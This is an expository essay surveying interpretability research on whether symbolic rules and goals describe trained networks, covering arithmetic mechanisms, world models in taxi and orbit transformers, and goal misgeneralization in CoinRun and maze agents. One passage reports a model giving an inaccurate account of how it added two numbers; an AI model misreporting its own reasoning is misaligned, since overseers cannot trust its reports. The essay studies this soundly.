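A network could also pass these tests by storing an unrelated pattern for every combination of word and position, with no general way of binding the two. To check, McCoy and colleagues withheld some combinations while training the imitating model. In one experiment, the letter C never appeared in third position. If the patterns were unrelated, the model could only place letters from withheld combinations at random, and with three such letters it would be right one time in six. It did much better than chance for almost every network. With GPT-OSS, it clearly beat chance on five of the six tasks, and the exception was again arithmetic.

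### Why the idealised encodings were easier to read

McCoy and colleagues found the results for complex sentences most telling. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the reader reconstructed 71 percent of these sentences from the real vectors but 96 percent from the imitations. This is surprising because the reader had been trained only on real vectors.

Their explanation is that the real vectors have the structure of a tensor product representation, but with some noise. The reader learned to rely on that structure and made mistakes where it was noisy. The imitating model produced the same structure without the noise. Similarly, someone who learned the alphabet from one person's handwriting might make fewer mistakes with print, because its letter shapes are more regular.

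McCoy and colleagues take this to favour limitivism, Smolensky's view that networks become exactly symbolic only in a limit. An eliminativist would have trouble explaining why the reader came to depend on symbolic structure if the vectors had none, and an implementationalist would have to explain why the real vectors fell short of it. McCoy and colleagues do not commit to a particular limit, but suggest that it might involve more training, larger networks, greater numerical precision or less noise.

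The case against eliminativism seems strong to the extent that these tasks are typical, but the case against implementationalism is weaker. A symbol system running on noisy material would also produce vectors that are harder to read than ideal ones, and this is one of the two meanings of "approximately true" that Antony and Levine accepted. The vector for a full stop probably also carries other information, such as what is likely to come next, which might make the word order harder to read even if it were stored exactly. Some of the edits may have failed because of the roles the researchers chose, rather than any inexactness in GPT-OSS.

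To decide between the two views, we would need to know whether the deviations from symbolic structure do anything useful. If they are only noise, "a symbol system with glitches" is a fair description. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the deviations help networks combine systematic structure with looser statistical associations, as ordinary language seems to require, but their experiments do not test this.

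### What the method leaves open

DISCOVER cannot show that a network uses exactly the roles the researcher supplied. A network that tracked positions only from the left would also get a perfect score with roles that count from both ends, because those roles include the left-hand count. The method shows that the imitation contains everything the decoder needs, but it may also include distinctions that are absent from the network. An earlier version of the method found the roles automatically, but McCoy and colleagues supplied the roles themselves to concentrate on how networks represent structure. They also chose tasks that a short symbolic program could do perfectly, so their scores may not carry over to tasks without such a program.

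The method also describes only the vectors, not how the network produces or uses them. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a finished feather instead of studying how feathers grow. In arithmetic, this leaves out most of what we would like to know. Each imitation is a sum with a separate contribution from each number in the problem, so no part of it depends on two numbers jointly. It can record that 3 and −4 are to be multiplied, but GPT-OSS still has to do the multiplication. Other researchers who studied how networks calculate found much less uniformity.

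### Addition as rotation

The closest fit comes from small networks that learned modular addition, which is addition on a clock with any number of hours. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on this task and worked out the algorithm the networks had learned.

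The networks turn each number into an angle. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which points in the same direction as 60 degrees, or two o'clock. The networks represent an angle by its sine and cosine, and combine two angles with identities from school trigonometry such as

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

Each possible answer then gets a score that is highest when its angle matches the total. On a clock with 100 hours, the answers next to the right one would score almost as well (the cosine of 3.6 degrees is 0.998). Using several speeds of rotation at once separates them, because only the right answer scores highly at every speed. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight speeds.

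Nanda and colleagues confirmed the algorithm by analysing the weights and activations and by removing parts of the rotations to see how performance changed. They also followed it through training. The networks first memorised their examples, and only much later began to get new sums right. This change looked sudden from the outputs, but inside the networks the rotation mechanism gradually grew stronger, and the memorised answers then faded.

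This algorithm works with angles, and the rule "add the numbers and take the remainder" holds because angles wrap around. It is not a more detailed version of the rule, which fits Smolensky's claim that the lower level obeys different laws. The algorithm also shows that a useful description can lie between the everyday concepts of a task and the individual units. A mathematician can state it precisely in a few lines, without listing the weights, using concepts that few people would think of when adding.

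A symbolic description that closely fits one network may not fit another as well. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* recounts that later researchers got qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition by changing the training settings. A poor fit can also result from how researchers analyze a network. Networks that learned modular multiplication had seemed to use a messier, less interpretable method than those that learned addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the analysis, which had used the mathematics appropriate to addition. Analysis with the mathematics appropriate to multiplication showed that the networks convert multiplication into addition and then use rotations.

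Arithmetic on a seven-hour clock shows how multiplication can be converted into addition. Every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 on this clock. 3² is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and 3³ is 27, which leaves 6. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents 2 and 3 to get 5, and 3⁵ is 243, which leaves 5. Multiplying directly gives 12, which also leaves 5. Before someone thought to describe the networks in terms of exponents, it was easy to conclude that they had no simple algorithm.

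### Heuristics in language models

Language models learn arithmetic while learning to predict text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models on two-number problems such as 226 − 68. They swapped in activations from other problems to find the parts of each model that affected its answer. In Llama 3 8B, their main example, these parts accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance. In the later layers, where the answer forms, about 200 units per layer, or roughly 1.5 percent, were enough.

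Most of these units responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the probability of every answer in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, when both numbers were the same, or when the result left a certain remainder when divided by a particular number. A few patterns together can determine the answer, although no single one does. For example, the numbers from 150 to 180 that end in 8 are 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the patterns work together in no particular order. The heuristics behave like the soft constraints in Smolensky's circuit network.

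Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91 percent of the most important units to at least one type of heuristic. Switching off all the units of one type reduced accuracy on the problems that heuristic applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, and had less effect on other problems. Some accuracy remained, partly because other heuristics still supported the right answer.

The heuristics are only approximate descriptions. A unit was matched to a heuristic if the problems that activated it most overlapped by at least 60 percent with those the heuristic predicted, so a unit for even numbers might fail to respond to 226. Problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong had, on average, more relevant heuristics than those it got right, but the heuristics gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. To tell whether the model would get a problem right, someone would therefore need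 to know how strongly each unit responded as well as which heuristics applied.

Later work suggests that the heuristics are less narrow than they sound. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as equations, word problems and Python code. A small core of units was important in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but not another, copying these units' activations from the successful run to the failed one fixed over 97 percent of the errors in addition and subtraction. The models therefore seem to use shared machinery across formats for the last stage of the calculation. But the copied activations come from layers where the model has already begun to form the right answer, so the repair does not explain what went wrong in earlier layers.

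Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports a similar mixture in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. It traces how the model adds 36 and 59. One path works with rough sizes, so a number near 36 plus a number near 60 gives something near 92. A parallel path works only with last digits, so a 6 and a 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they single out 95. The second path uses what amounts to a memorised table of single-digit sums, much like the one children learn, but nothing in the traced paths corresponds to carrying a 1.

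The entry for 6 and 9 was also active in text that does not look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995, apparently by adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998. "6 plus 9 ends in 5" therefore describes this component well across very different texts, even though "the column method" is a bad description of the whole calculation.

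When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They checked that it had used the same two paths as before. They attribute the mismatch to the model learning to describe addition from explanations in its training text, and learning to add by a separate process. The model's account is therefore a rule description like any other, and has to be tested against what happens inside the model. But if a model writes out the column method before answering, each written step becomes part of its input, so the rule could be among the causes of the answer, as in Smolensky's account of conscious rule-following.

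*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) argues that three language models add with a version of the clock algorithm rather than by heuristics. On this account, a model places numbers along a helix, a spiral that records both a number's size and its position in repeating cycles such as the last digit. It then combines the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum. A formula with nine adjustable parameters fitted the activations at some layers better than a standard statistical summary with 27 dimensions. Nikankin and colleagues think these cycles are only part of a more complex mechanism, and that many of the heuristics rely on them.

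The two accounts may be less opposed than they look. A unit that responds to results with a certain remainder could carry out one small part of a rotation. The helix would then be a simpler description than the heuristics but would leave more unexplained. Dennett thought the choice between such descriptions could depend on one's purpose. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) adds the possibility that a single model contains both heuristics and an exact method, and acknowledges that its tests could not rule out exact computation.

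An orderly internal representation of numbers does not establish whether a model has a general method for adding them. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that a small Llama model trained on arithmetic still failed on sums with more digits than those in its training data, even when its internal representation of the numbers had improved.

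### Where the symbols belong

Some researchers think the success of neural networks calls for a different account of what symbolic theories describe. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) draws on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between levels of analysis. The computational level concerns the problem a system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and processes the system uses to approximate that solution, and the implementation level concerns how these are physically realised. Marr's example was flight, where aerodynamics explains why birds can fly, and feathers and muscles explain how they do it.

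Griffiths and colleagues place symbols mainly at the computational level. The traditional evidence for symbols in the mind is that people can combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce an unlimited number of new sentences, and learn rules from few examples. By the standards applied to people, networks now do all three well enough that these abilities are no longer good evidence of symbols at the algorithmic level. About 67 percent of the sentences that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, produced had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data. But networks develop these abilities after training on language, computer code and mathematics, all of which are symbolic systems or products of them. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that symbolic theories describe the problems that people and networks must solve, and that networks may show how minds approximate the solutions.

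In modular addition, for example, the rule "add and take the remainder" specifies the problem. It also explains why training produced a network that rotates angles, since a network that computed a different function would have made errors. On this view, a symbolic rule can describe a task exactly without describing how the network performs it.

In *Language and Thought*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2025) also looks outside the network, arguing that the important symbolic system is natural language itself. He points out that the only AI systems that reason well across many subjects are those trained extensively on language. He suggests that this is because language leaves out so much. *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes, little more than thirty seconds of very low-quality video. Such a compressed description of the world makes it much easier to predict what comes next. If he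 is right, a network's general reasoning could depend on symbols even if the network processes them by entirely non-symbolic means.

In the later paper, McCoy and colleagues hold that symbols matter in the internal processing of networks as well as in their training. Griffiths and colleagues disagree on this point, although McCoy co-wrote both papers. Griffiths and colleagues had asked for new kinds of evidence about the algorithmic level, and the edits to GPT-OSS seem to provide it. If subtracting "polite" from one role and adding it to another changes the output as though the sentence had changed, then the roles and fillers describe something that GPT-OSS uses, not only the problem it was given.

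But Marr's algorithmic level also includes processes, and on these the arithmetic studies are closer to Griffiths and colleagues' view. One reading consistent with all the results is that language models represent which number goes where in a nearly symbolic way, then calculate the answer using soft constraints that don't resemble the rules of arithmetic. This is still a conjecture, because the evidence about representation and the evidence about calculation come from different models. Researchers could test it by running DISCOVER and a search for heuristics on the same model with the same problems.

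## Where the descriptions fail: unusual inputs

Most of the studies of arithmetic and sentence structure tested networks on inputs much like their training data. A description that fits those inputs may still fail on unusual ones, in either of two ways that are easy to confuse.

A rule can fail to describe a network on unusual inputs in two ways. First, the network may stop obeying a rule that is correct for its task. If a network that gives directions in Manhattan directs a driver onto a street that doesn't exist, the mistake is in the network's output, not the map. Second, the network may keep working as it did before, but in a way our description no longer predicts. Suppose a network has to judge whether the brackets in a string are properly nested, and every badly nested string in its training data also has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The network can classify all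 the training strings correctly just by counting. If it does, "it checks the nesting" will be an excellent description until someone enters "))((", which the network accepts because the numbers are equal.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that set up this situation with 270 small transformers. Every network classified familiar strings with at least 99 percent accuracy. The researchers then gave the networks 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting. One group of networks accepted nearly all of these, which is consistent with counting brackets, and another rejected most of them, which is consistent with checking the nesting. A small third group accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket. These networks can't have used that rule on familiar strings, because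 it would have misclassified half of the incorrect ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early in training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

Counting and checking the nesting fit the training data equally well, so the networks that counted made a mistake only if someone had intended them to check the nesting. The first kind of failure is always relative to a standard from outside the network, such as this intention. The second kind is a mismatch between the network and what someone believes about it.

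When a network that people think checks nesting accepts "))((", the network gives a wrong answer and the description fails to predict it. Each failure can also occur alone. The small network that compared pairs of objects gave wrong answers for a few inputs, but anyone who knew its formula could predict every mistake. A description can also predict a wrong answer when the network gives the right one.

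### When the simplification fails and the network doesn't

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found several cases of this. They trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To predict which type of bracket closes next, a network has to find the most recent unclosed bracket. Transformers find relevant earlier symbols with components called attention heads. A head compares a list of numbers for the current position (the query) with a list for each earlier position (the key), and takes most of its information from the positions whose keys match best. In these networks, the second-layer head matched brackets by nesting depth.

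Researchers often try to understand such a head by simplifying it, and Friedman and colleagues did this in three ways. First, they kept only the few directions in which the keys and queries varied most. Second, they sorted the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster. They based both simplifications on 1,000 training strings. Third, they made the head attend only to the best-matching position instead of several. They then measured how far each simplified head's attention differed from the original's, and how often the simplified and original networks made the same prediction.

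The simplified network that kept only four of 32 directions agreed with the original on nearly 100 percent of predictions for familiar arrangements of brackets. On unfamiliar arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often differed from it. Someone who relied on this simplification would have underestimated how well the original generalises. The third simplification matched the original well on unfamiliar arrangements. But on strings nested more deeply than any in training, it was slightly more accurate than the original, which was right about 75 percent of the time, so someone who relied on it would have overestimated how well the original generalises.

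The first two simplifications seem to have failed because they kept the information that varied most in familiar strings, which was mainly coarse, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. They lost some of the finer information about depth, which varied less but which the network needed for harder strings.

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on somewhat larger transformers trained to predict Java code. Agreement was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Simplifying one head, which helped the network repeat words from earlier in the code, reduced agreement to 75 percent on Java and to as little as 61 percent on the unfamiliar languages. But they found no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, or in a third task where networks had to use a familiar verb in new combinations. How well a simplification matches the network on new inputs therefore depends on whether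 those inputs need something it left out, which is hard to know in advance.

In *Position*, which argues for studying how networks develop during training, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) make this a general recommendation. They warn that researchers who check an explanation only on the kind of data that suggested it may wrongly believe they understand the network. They say an explanation that identifies a real mechanism should also predict when the network will generalise and when it will fail, in situations that keep the mechanism intact but make shortcuts useless. They offer no new experiments, but the bracket networks show why this extra test is needed.

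### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, studied the first kind of failure, in which a network breaks the rules of its task. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and trained transformers on taxi routes. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and directions such as "north" and "south-west". One network, with 89 million weights, learned from shortest routes, and another, with 1.5 billion, learned from random ones. Both nearly always chose a legal next turn, and 97 percent of the first network's routes between new pairs of places were the shortest possible.

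The researchers then forced detours. At each turn, with a certain probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn that still left a route to the destination. The table shows how many of the resulting routes were valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Network trained on shortest routes | Network trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
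| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

When the researchers instead forced the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability, the score of the network trained on random routes fell to 51 percent at the highest detour rate.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that neither network had a coherent map of the city. The map they reconstructed from the second network's routes contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. They also reconstructed a map from correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate. That map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors did not seem to be occasional slips in using a correct map.

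Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the network trained on random routes and disagreed. They could reliably identify 99.6 percent of the intersections from its activations. When they changed the position recorded in the activations to a different intersection near the destination, the network chose the correct turn for the new position in 93 percent of 200 cases. The network therefore had a good map and used it, but the position it recorded was sometimes wrong.

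The network stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, so when the signal for the true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can take over. Beckmann and colleagues found that the signal weakened sharply when a taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination, a situation that hardly ever occurred in training but that forced detours often cause. The check with random errors was misleading because the network's errors were concentrated in certain situations rather than spread at random.

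In Chomsky's terms, this network had the competence but failed in performance. The evidence for that is good but incomplete. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position throughout their own version of the detour test, success rose only from 63 to 72 percent. Their defence also does not extend to networks trained on shortest routes. They could reliably identify only 13 percent of the intersections in the one they examined, so the original verdict may well be right for that network.

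### Planetary orbits without Newton's law

In a later study, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the paths of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions, even in solar systems it had not seen. The researchers wanted to know whether it had recovered Newton's law of gravitation, which states that the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them:

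*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²

The researchers fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet, using the true force at 1 percent of the points on the orbits in our own solar system. Its predictions were poor, although a network that already relied on Newton's law should need few examples. They then fine-tuned it further on thousands of simulated systems and used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of the network's predictions. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they replaced the network with a simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times.

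It is unclear which kind of failure this is. The network's predicted paths obeyed Newton's law almost perfectly, and a problem appeared only on the new task. The network may have been predicting orbits without using Newtonian mechanics, although its accuracy made "it has learned Newtonian mechanics" a natural description.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) supports this reading. It traces part of the problem to how the network received positions. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own symbol, so the network had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring places, which it did only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, in a simpler setting with one planet. They also added noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up.

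Their transformers then predicted orbits well, but the method depended on how many past positions they received. A network that received 100 past positions represented the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly and the gravitational force less well. It appeared to fit an ellipse to those positions and continue the curve. A network that received only the last two positions represented the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. The ellipse-fitting network made more accurate long-range predictions.

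On ordinary orbits, both methods give nearly the same answers. If a collision knocks a planet onto a new orbit, two positions after the collision are enough to calculate the new path from the force. At that point, a network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions would still be using 98 from the old orbit. Liu and colleagues suspect that only the force-based network would cope with radically new situations, but they did not test this.

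### Larger models

The taxi and orbit networks were small by current standards, and each had learned from a single type of data. The same researchers ran more limited tests on general language models. In the taxi paper, Vafa and colleagues gave several models puzzles about which of three people sits in which seat. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues. But when two different sets of clues leave the same arrangements possible, any further clue should be acceptable after both sets or neither. GPT-4 scored 0.21 on a measure of this consistency that ranges from 0 to 1.

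In the orbit paper, Vafa and colleagues tested three leading models of 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's path and the size of the force at 10 of 450 points, and had to predict the force at the others. Most of the results were poor, although the models' training text contained a great deal of physics. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, so the models may not have connected the problem with a law they could have stated. Smolensky's account of conscious rule-following allows for this, since a network can store a rule without retrieving it when it applies. Much more capable models have since replaced all three, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

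Varied training data mattered much more than size for the taxi networks. In Beckmann and colleagues' detour test, the large network succeeded 63 percent of the time, while a network with the same number of layers but about a quarter of the width did better, at 78 percent. A large network trained on slight variations of the shortest routes succeeded on only 0.2 percent of the same tests.

### Gradual and abrupt failure

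Smolensky expected networks to degrade gracefully outside ideal conditions, as his circuit model was meant to, and symbolic programs to be brittle. The taxi network trained on random routes partly supports this, since it still produced valid routes 97 percent of the time when half its turns could be replaced. Beckmann and colleagues' analysis suggests that this is because intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns in the network. When the signal for the true position weakens a little, the intersection that replaces it usually allows the same turns, so the next move is legal and the network can recover its position from earlier steps. When the signal is weaker, the wrong intersection typically shares only a third of its legal turns with the right one, and when the signal is weakest, it shares none.

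The change inside the network is therefore gradual. But a turn is either legal or illegal, so the driver notices nothing until the network sends the taxi into a street that doesn't exist.

The network trained on shortest routes failed much more abruptly. Its training routes averaged about 40 turns, so with a 1 percent chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of routes would contain at least one. The share of invalid routes rose from 1 to 31 percent, which suggests that a single detour usually made a route invalid. The success rate fell gradually as detours became more common, largely because more routes contained one, so a smooth decline in an average can consist entirely of abrupt failures on individual routes.

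The most likely reason for the difference is that the second network's random training routes included many situations like those that follow a detour, while the first network's training data contained only shortest routes. Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in the board game Othello. A network trained on artificially generated games played almost perfectly after forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Riley and Smolensky's circuit network had relevant constraints for every question because they had given it an atom for every legal combination, but training doesn't guarantee that a network will have relevant constraints for every input.

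Symbolic programs also do better in this comparison than Smolensky's argument suggests. A conventional program with a correct map would have found a valid route after every detour. His examples of brittleness involved missing or contradictory information, but a detour involves neither, since the driver's question still has a definite answer. The taxi results therefore do not test his claim about badly posed questions, though they do show that a network can be more brittle than a symbolic program when a situation is merely unfamiliar.

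### What a good average hides

If unusual situations make up a fraction *q* of the inputs, then

average error = (1 − *q*) × error in familiar situations + *q* × error in unusual situations

When *q* is small, the last term is small however badly the network does. In Beckmann and colleagues' study, taxis that had made at least 60 moves and were still at least 20 from their destination accounted for 0.1 percent of situations in training and 5.4 percent in a harder test. Even if the network had gone wrong in all of these situations, its average error would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points in training, compared with 5.4 in the harder test. For the bracket networks, *q* was zero in training, so nobody could have told from a network's accuracy on familiar strings which rule it would follow on the others.

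Vafa and colleagues give an extreme example in which two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. Any column with space left is a legal choice. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions. The description "it knows which columns are full" would fit this program very well on average, but the errors would all come after the first column had filled up.

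To find where a description stops holding, researchers therefore have to deliberately test unusual situations or look for warning signs inside the network. Li and colleagues had some success with the second approach. On familiar strings, some attention heads distinguished the positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones, a sign of bad nesting. Networks with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings too, so the researchers could predict a network's behavior on those strings from its activations on familiar data alone.

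Oddly, when they disabled these heads, they found that some had been making the networks less likely to follow the nesting rule. So a feature can help predict how a network will behave without being part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. But Li and colleagues had hundreds of networks to compare and only a few rules to choose between, advantages that someone studying a single large language model usually lacks.

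## Whether a learned goal is a summary of behaviour

People describe trained networks in terms of goals as well as rules. Like a rule, a goal description such as "it wants the coin" is meant to predict what a network will do in situations nobody has tried. Smolensky wrote less about goals than about rules, but his remarks on goals are a useful starting point.

### Goal conditions

In his 1988 article, Smolensky proposed that cognitive systems differ from the many other systems that obey differential equations by keeping a large number of "goal conditions" satisfied across a wide variety of environments. A cockroach, for example, keeps its intake of food and oxygen within narrow limits almost anywhere. A river also responds sensitively to its surroundings, but going downhill is about the only condition it can satisfy in many different environments. Smolensky considered the difference a matter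 of degree, and he regarded this property as necessary for cognition but not sufficient.

Smolensky used "goal" in a teleological sense, meaning a condition that a system tends to bring about or maintain. A goal in the intentional sense requires the system to want that condition, and Smolensky thought that the networks of his day had nothing that deserved to be called an intentional psychology. When he wrote that a network had the goal of prediction, he meant that it reliably filled in missing information.

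In a note, he added that the more goals one ascribes to a system, the narrower the range of environments in which it meets them. Across all environments, a river has only the goal of flowing downhill. Between suitable pairs of places, it also has the goal of carrying messages from one to the other. A homing pigeon can do this for many more pairs. Crediting the river with delivering messages changes only the range of situations considered, and every goal in this sense holds over some such range.

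### From rules to goals

Smolensky's claim about rules can be extended to the goals of trained networks:

1. A network's weights and activations, together with its input, determine its behaviour.
2. "It wants X" describes the network at the conceptual level.
3. Conceptual-level descriptions of a network are approximate, unless the network implements them exactly.
4. Training tests whether the network behaves as if it wanted X only in the situations that training covers.
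5. Therefore, "it wants X" may fail to describe the network in other situations.

The claim that weights and activations determine behaviour is Smolensky's hypothesis (8a). The claim about approximation combines his hypothesis (8c) with his strict sense of "implementation". He also treated everyday talk of people's goals as approximate, but he did not apply this to agents trained by reward. The point about the limits of training comes from later machine learning research.

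The first premise is true of any artificial network, apart from the random numbers that some networks use to choose between actions. But it does little to support the third, because it is also true of a computer that a program describes exactly.

In the second premise, "It wants X" could mean only that the network's behaviour tends to lead to X, or it could mean that something inside the network represents X and steers behaviour towards it. Antony and Levine's worry about rules suggests that behaviour alone cannot establish the second, stronger claim.

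The third premise allows for an exception. A program that scores each predicted outcome and always picks the action whose predicted outcome scores highest has an exact goal, which is to maximise that score. Training might produce a network that does the same, but only research on actual networks can show how often this happens.

The fourth premise is the most secure, and it supports the conclusion without the third. Suppose a network exactly implements a goal that matches X in every training situation but not elsewhere. The description "it wants X" will then fail outside training, even though the network has a definite goal. Such a failure is therefore not enough to show that goals are approximate summaries, because another goal may describe the network better, and one has to check how well it does.

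### An agent that ran past the coin

The best-known example is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts at the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward only when it reaches a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

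An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore estimated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agent missed the coin slightly less often than this estimate implied. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that, in a later version of the experiment, a trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

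When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level learned to collect coins wherever they were. These results support the fourth premise. In the original training levels, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level were the same thing, and adding a few levels where they differed was enough to change what the agent learned.

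Langosco and colleagues also investigated what the original agent was pursuing instead. The agent had an actor that chose its actions and a critic that estimated future reward and was used only to train the actor. The critic gave much higher values at the end of the level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible. This suggested that the agent might be trying to reach the wall there, so the researchers tested the idea by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through every time, although the critic's estimate was typically highest just before it.

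So the reward was for the coin, the critic assigned high value to the wall, and the actor moved right. In training, all three were consistent with the same behaviour. Even for such a small system, there may be no single answer to what "the agent" wanted, although the actor is the part that matters for predicting behaviour.

### Three descriptions of the same agent

One could describe the CoinRun agent as having a different goal exactly, the intended goal approximately, or several goals that depend on the context.

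The results with the permeable wall favour a different goal, "get as far right as possible", but they do not distinguish this goal from a habit of moving right. A level in which the only way forward first leads left would help to tell them apart. An agent with the goal should turn back and go round, while an agent with only the habit should get stuck.

"It wants the coin" describes the agent very well on the training levels but poorly elsewhere. Compared with the baseline, a success rate of 59 percent is not the partial success it sounds like. The agent collects coins as long as they are at the right-hand end, much as Smolensky's river delivers messages as long as their destination is downstream.

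The choice of goal also affects what counts as a mistake. Smolensky proposed that a network's internal states represent its environment correctly to the extent that they help it meet its goal conditions. An agent that runs past the coin appears to have misread the level if its goal is the coin, but has read it correctly if its goal is the right-hand end. Smolensky also thought that one generally cannot trace such a failure to a particular internal state, so looking for the faulty part might not settle which goal to ascribe to the agent.

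An agent with context-dependent goals might head right most of the time but turn aside for a nearby coin. An average over random levels could easily hide this.

A suitable experiment would use pairs of levels that are identical except that the agent can see the coin in only one of them. The researchers would vary the coin's position and its distance from the shortest route to the end. The three descriptions make different predictions:

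| Description | Effect of making the coin visible | Exceptions to the description |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand end, exactly | None | Only failures of skill, such as falling into lava |
| Coin, approximately | More coins collected in most levels | More common as levels become less like those in training |
| Several goals, depending on context | Large in some kinds of level, small in others | Predictable from features of the level |

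The researchers could also replace the activations that record the coin's position with those from another level. If the agent's route never changed, its choice of route would not depend on that record. They should make their predictions in advance and test them on new levels, because a description that distinguishes enough contexts can fit any behaviour after the fact. Smolensky's trade-off carries this risk, since one can always credit a system with another goal by restricting the situations in which the goal is supposed to apply.

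### Cheese and corners

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports several tests of this kind on another of Langosco and colleagues' agents. The network has 3.5 million weights and had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in a five-by-five region at the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it, sometimes headed for the corner, and in some mazes reached neither.

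Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner diverged at a fork. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model using three distances correctly predicted the outcome in 82.4 percent of mazes it had not been fitted to. The distances were from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese in a straight line, and from the fork to the cheese along the corridors.

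The straight-line distance mattered even when the researchers took the walking distance into account. This is hard to explain if the network was weighing the cheese against the length of the journey, since it could not walk through walls. Mini and colleagues concluded that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of cheese, and they describe the network as having several context-dependent goals. That description makes about 38 percent fewer errors than "it wants the cheese", but it still gets more than one maze in six wrong. The researchers chose the three distances from a longer list because these had worked consistently, so the model was not a prediction made in advance.

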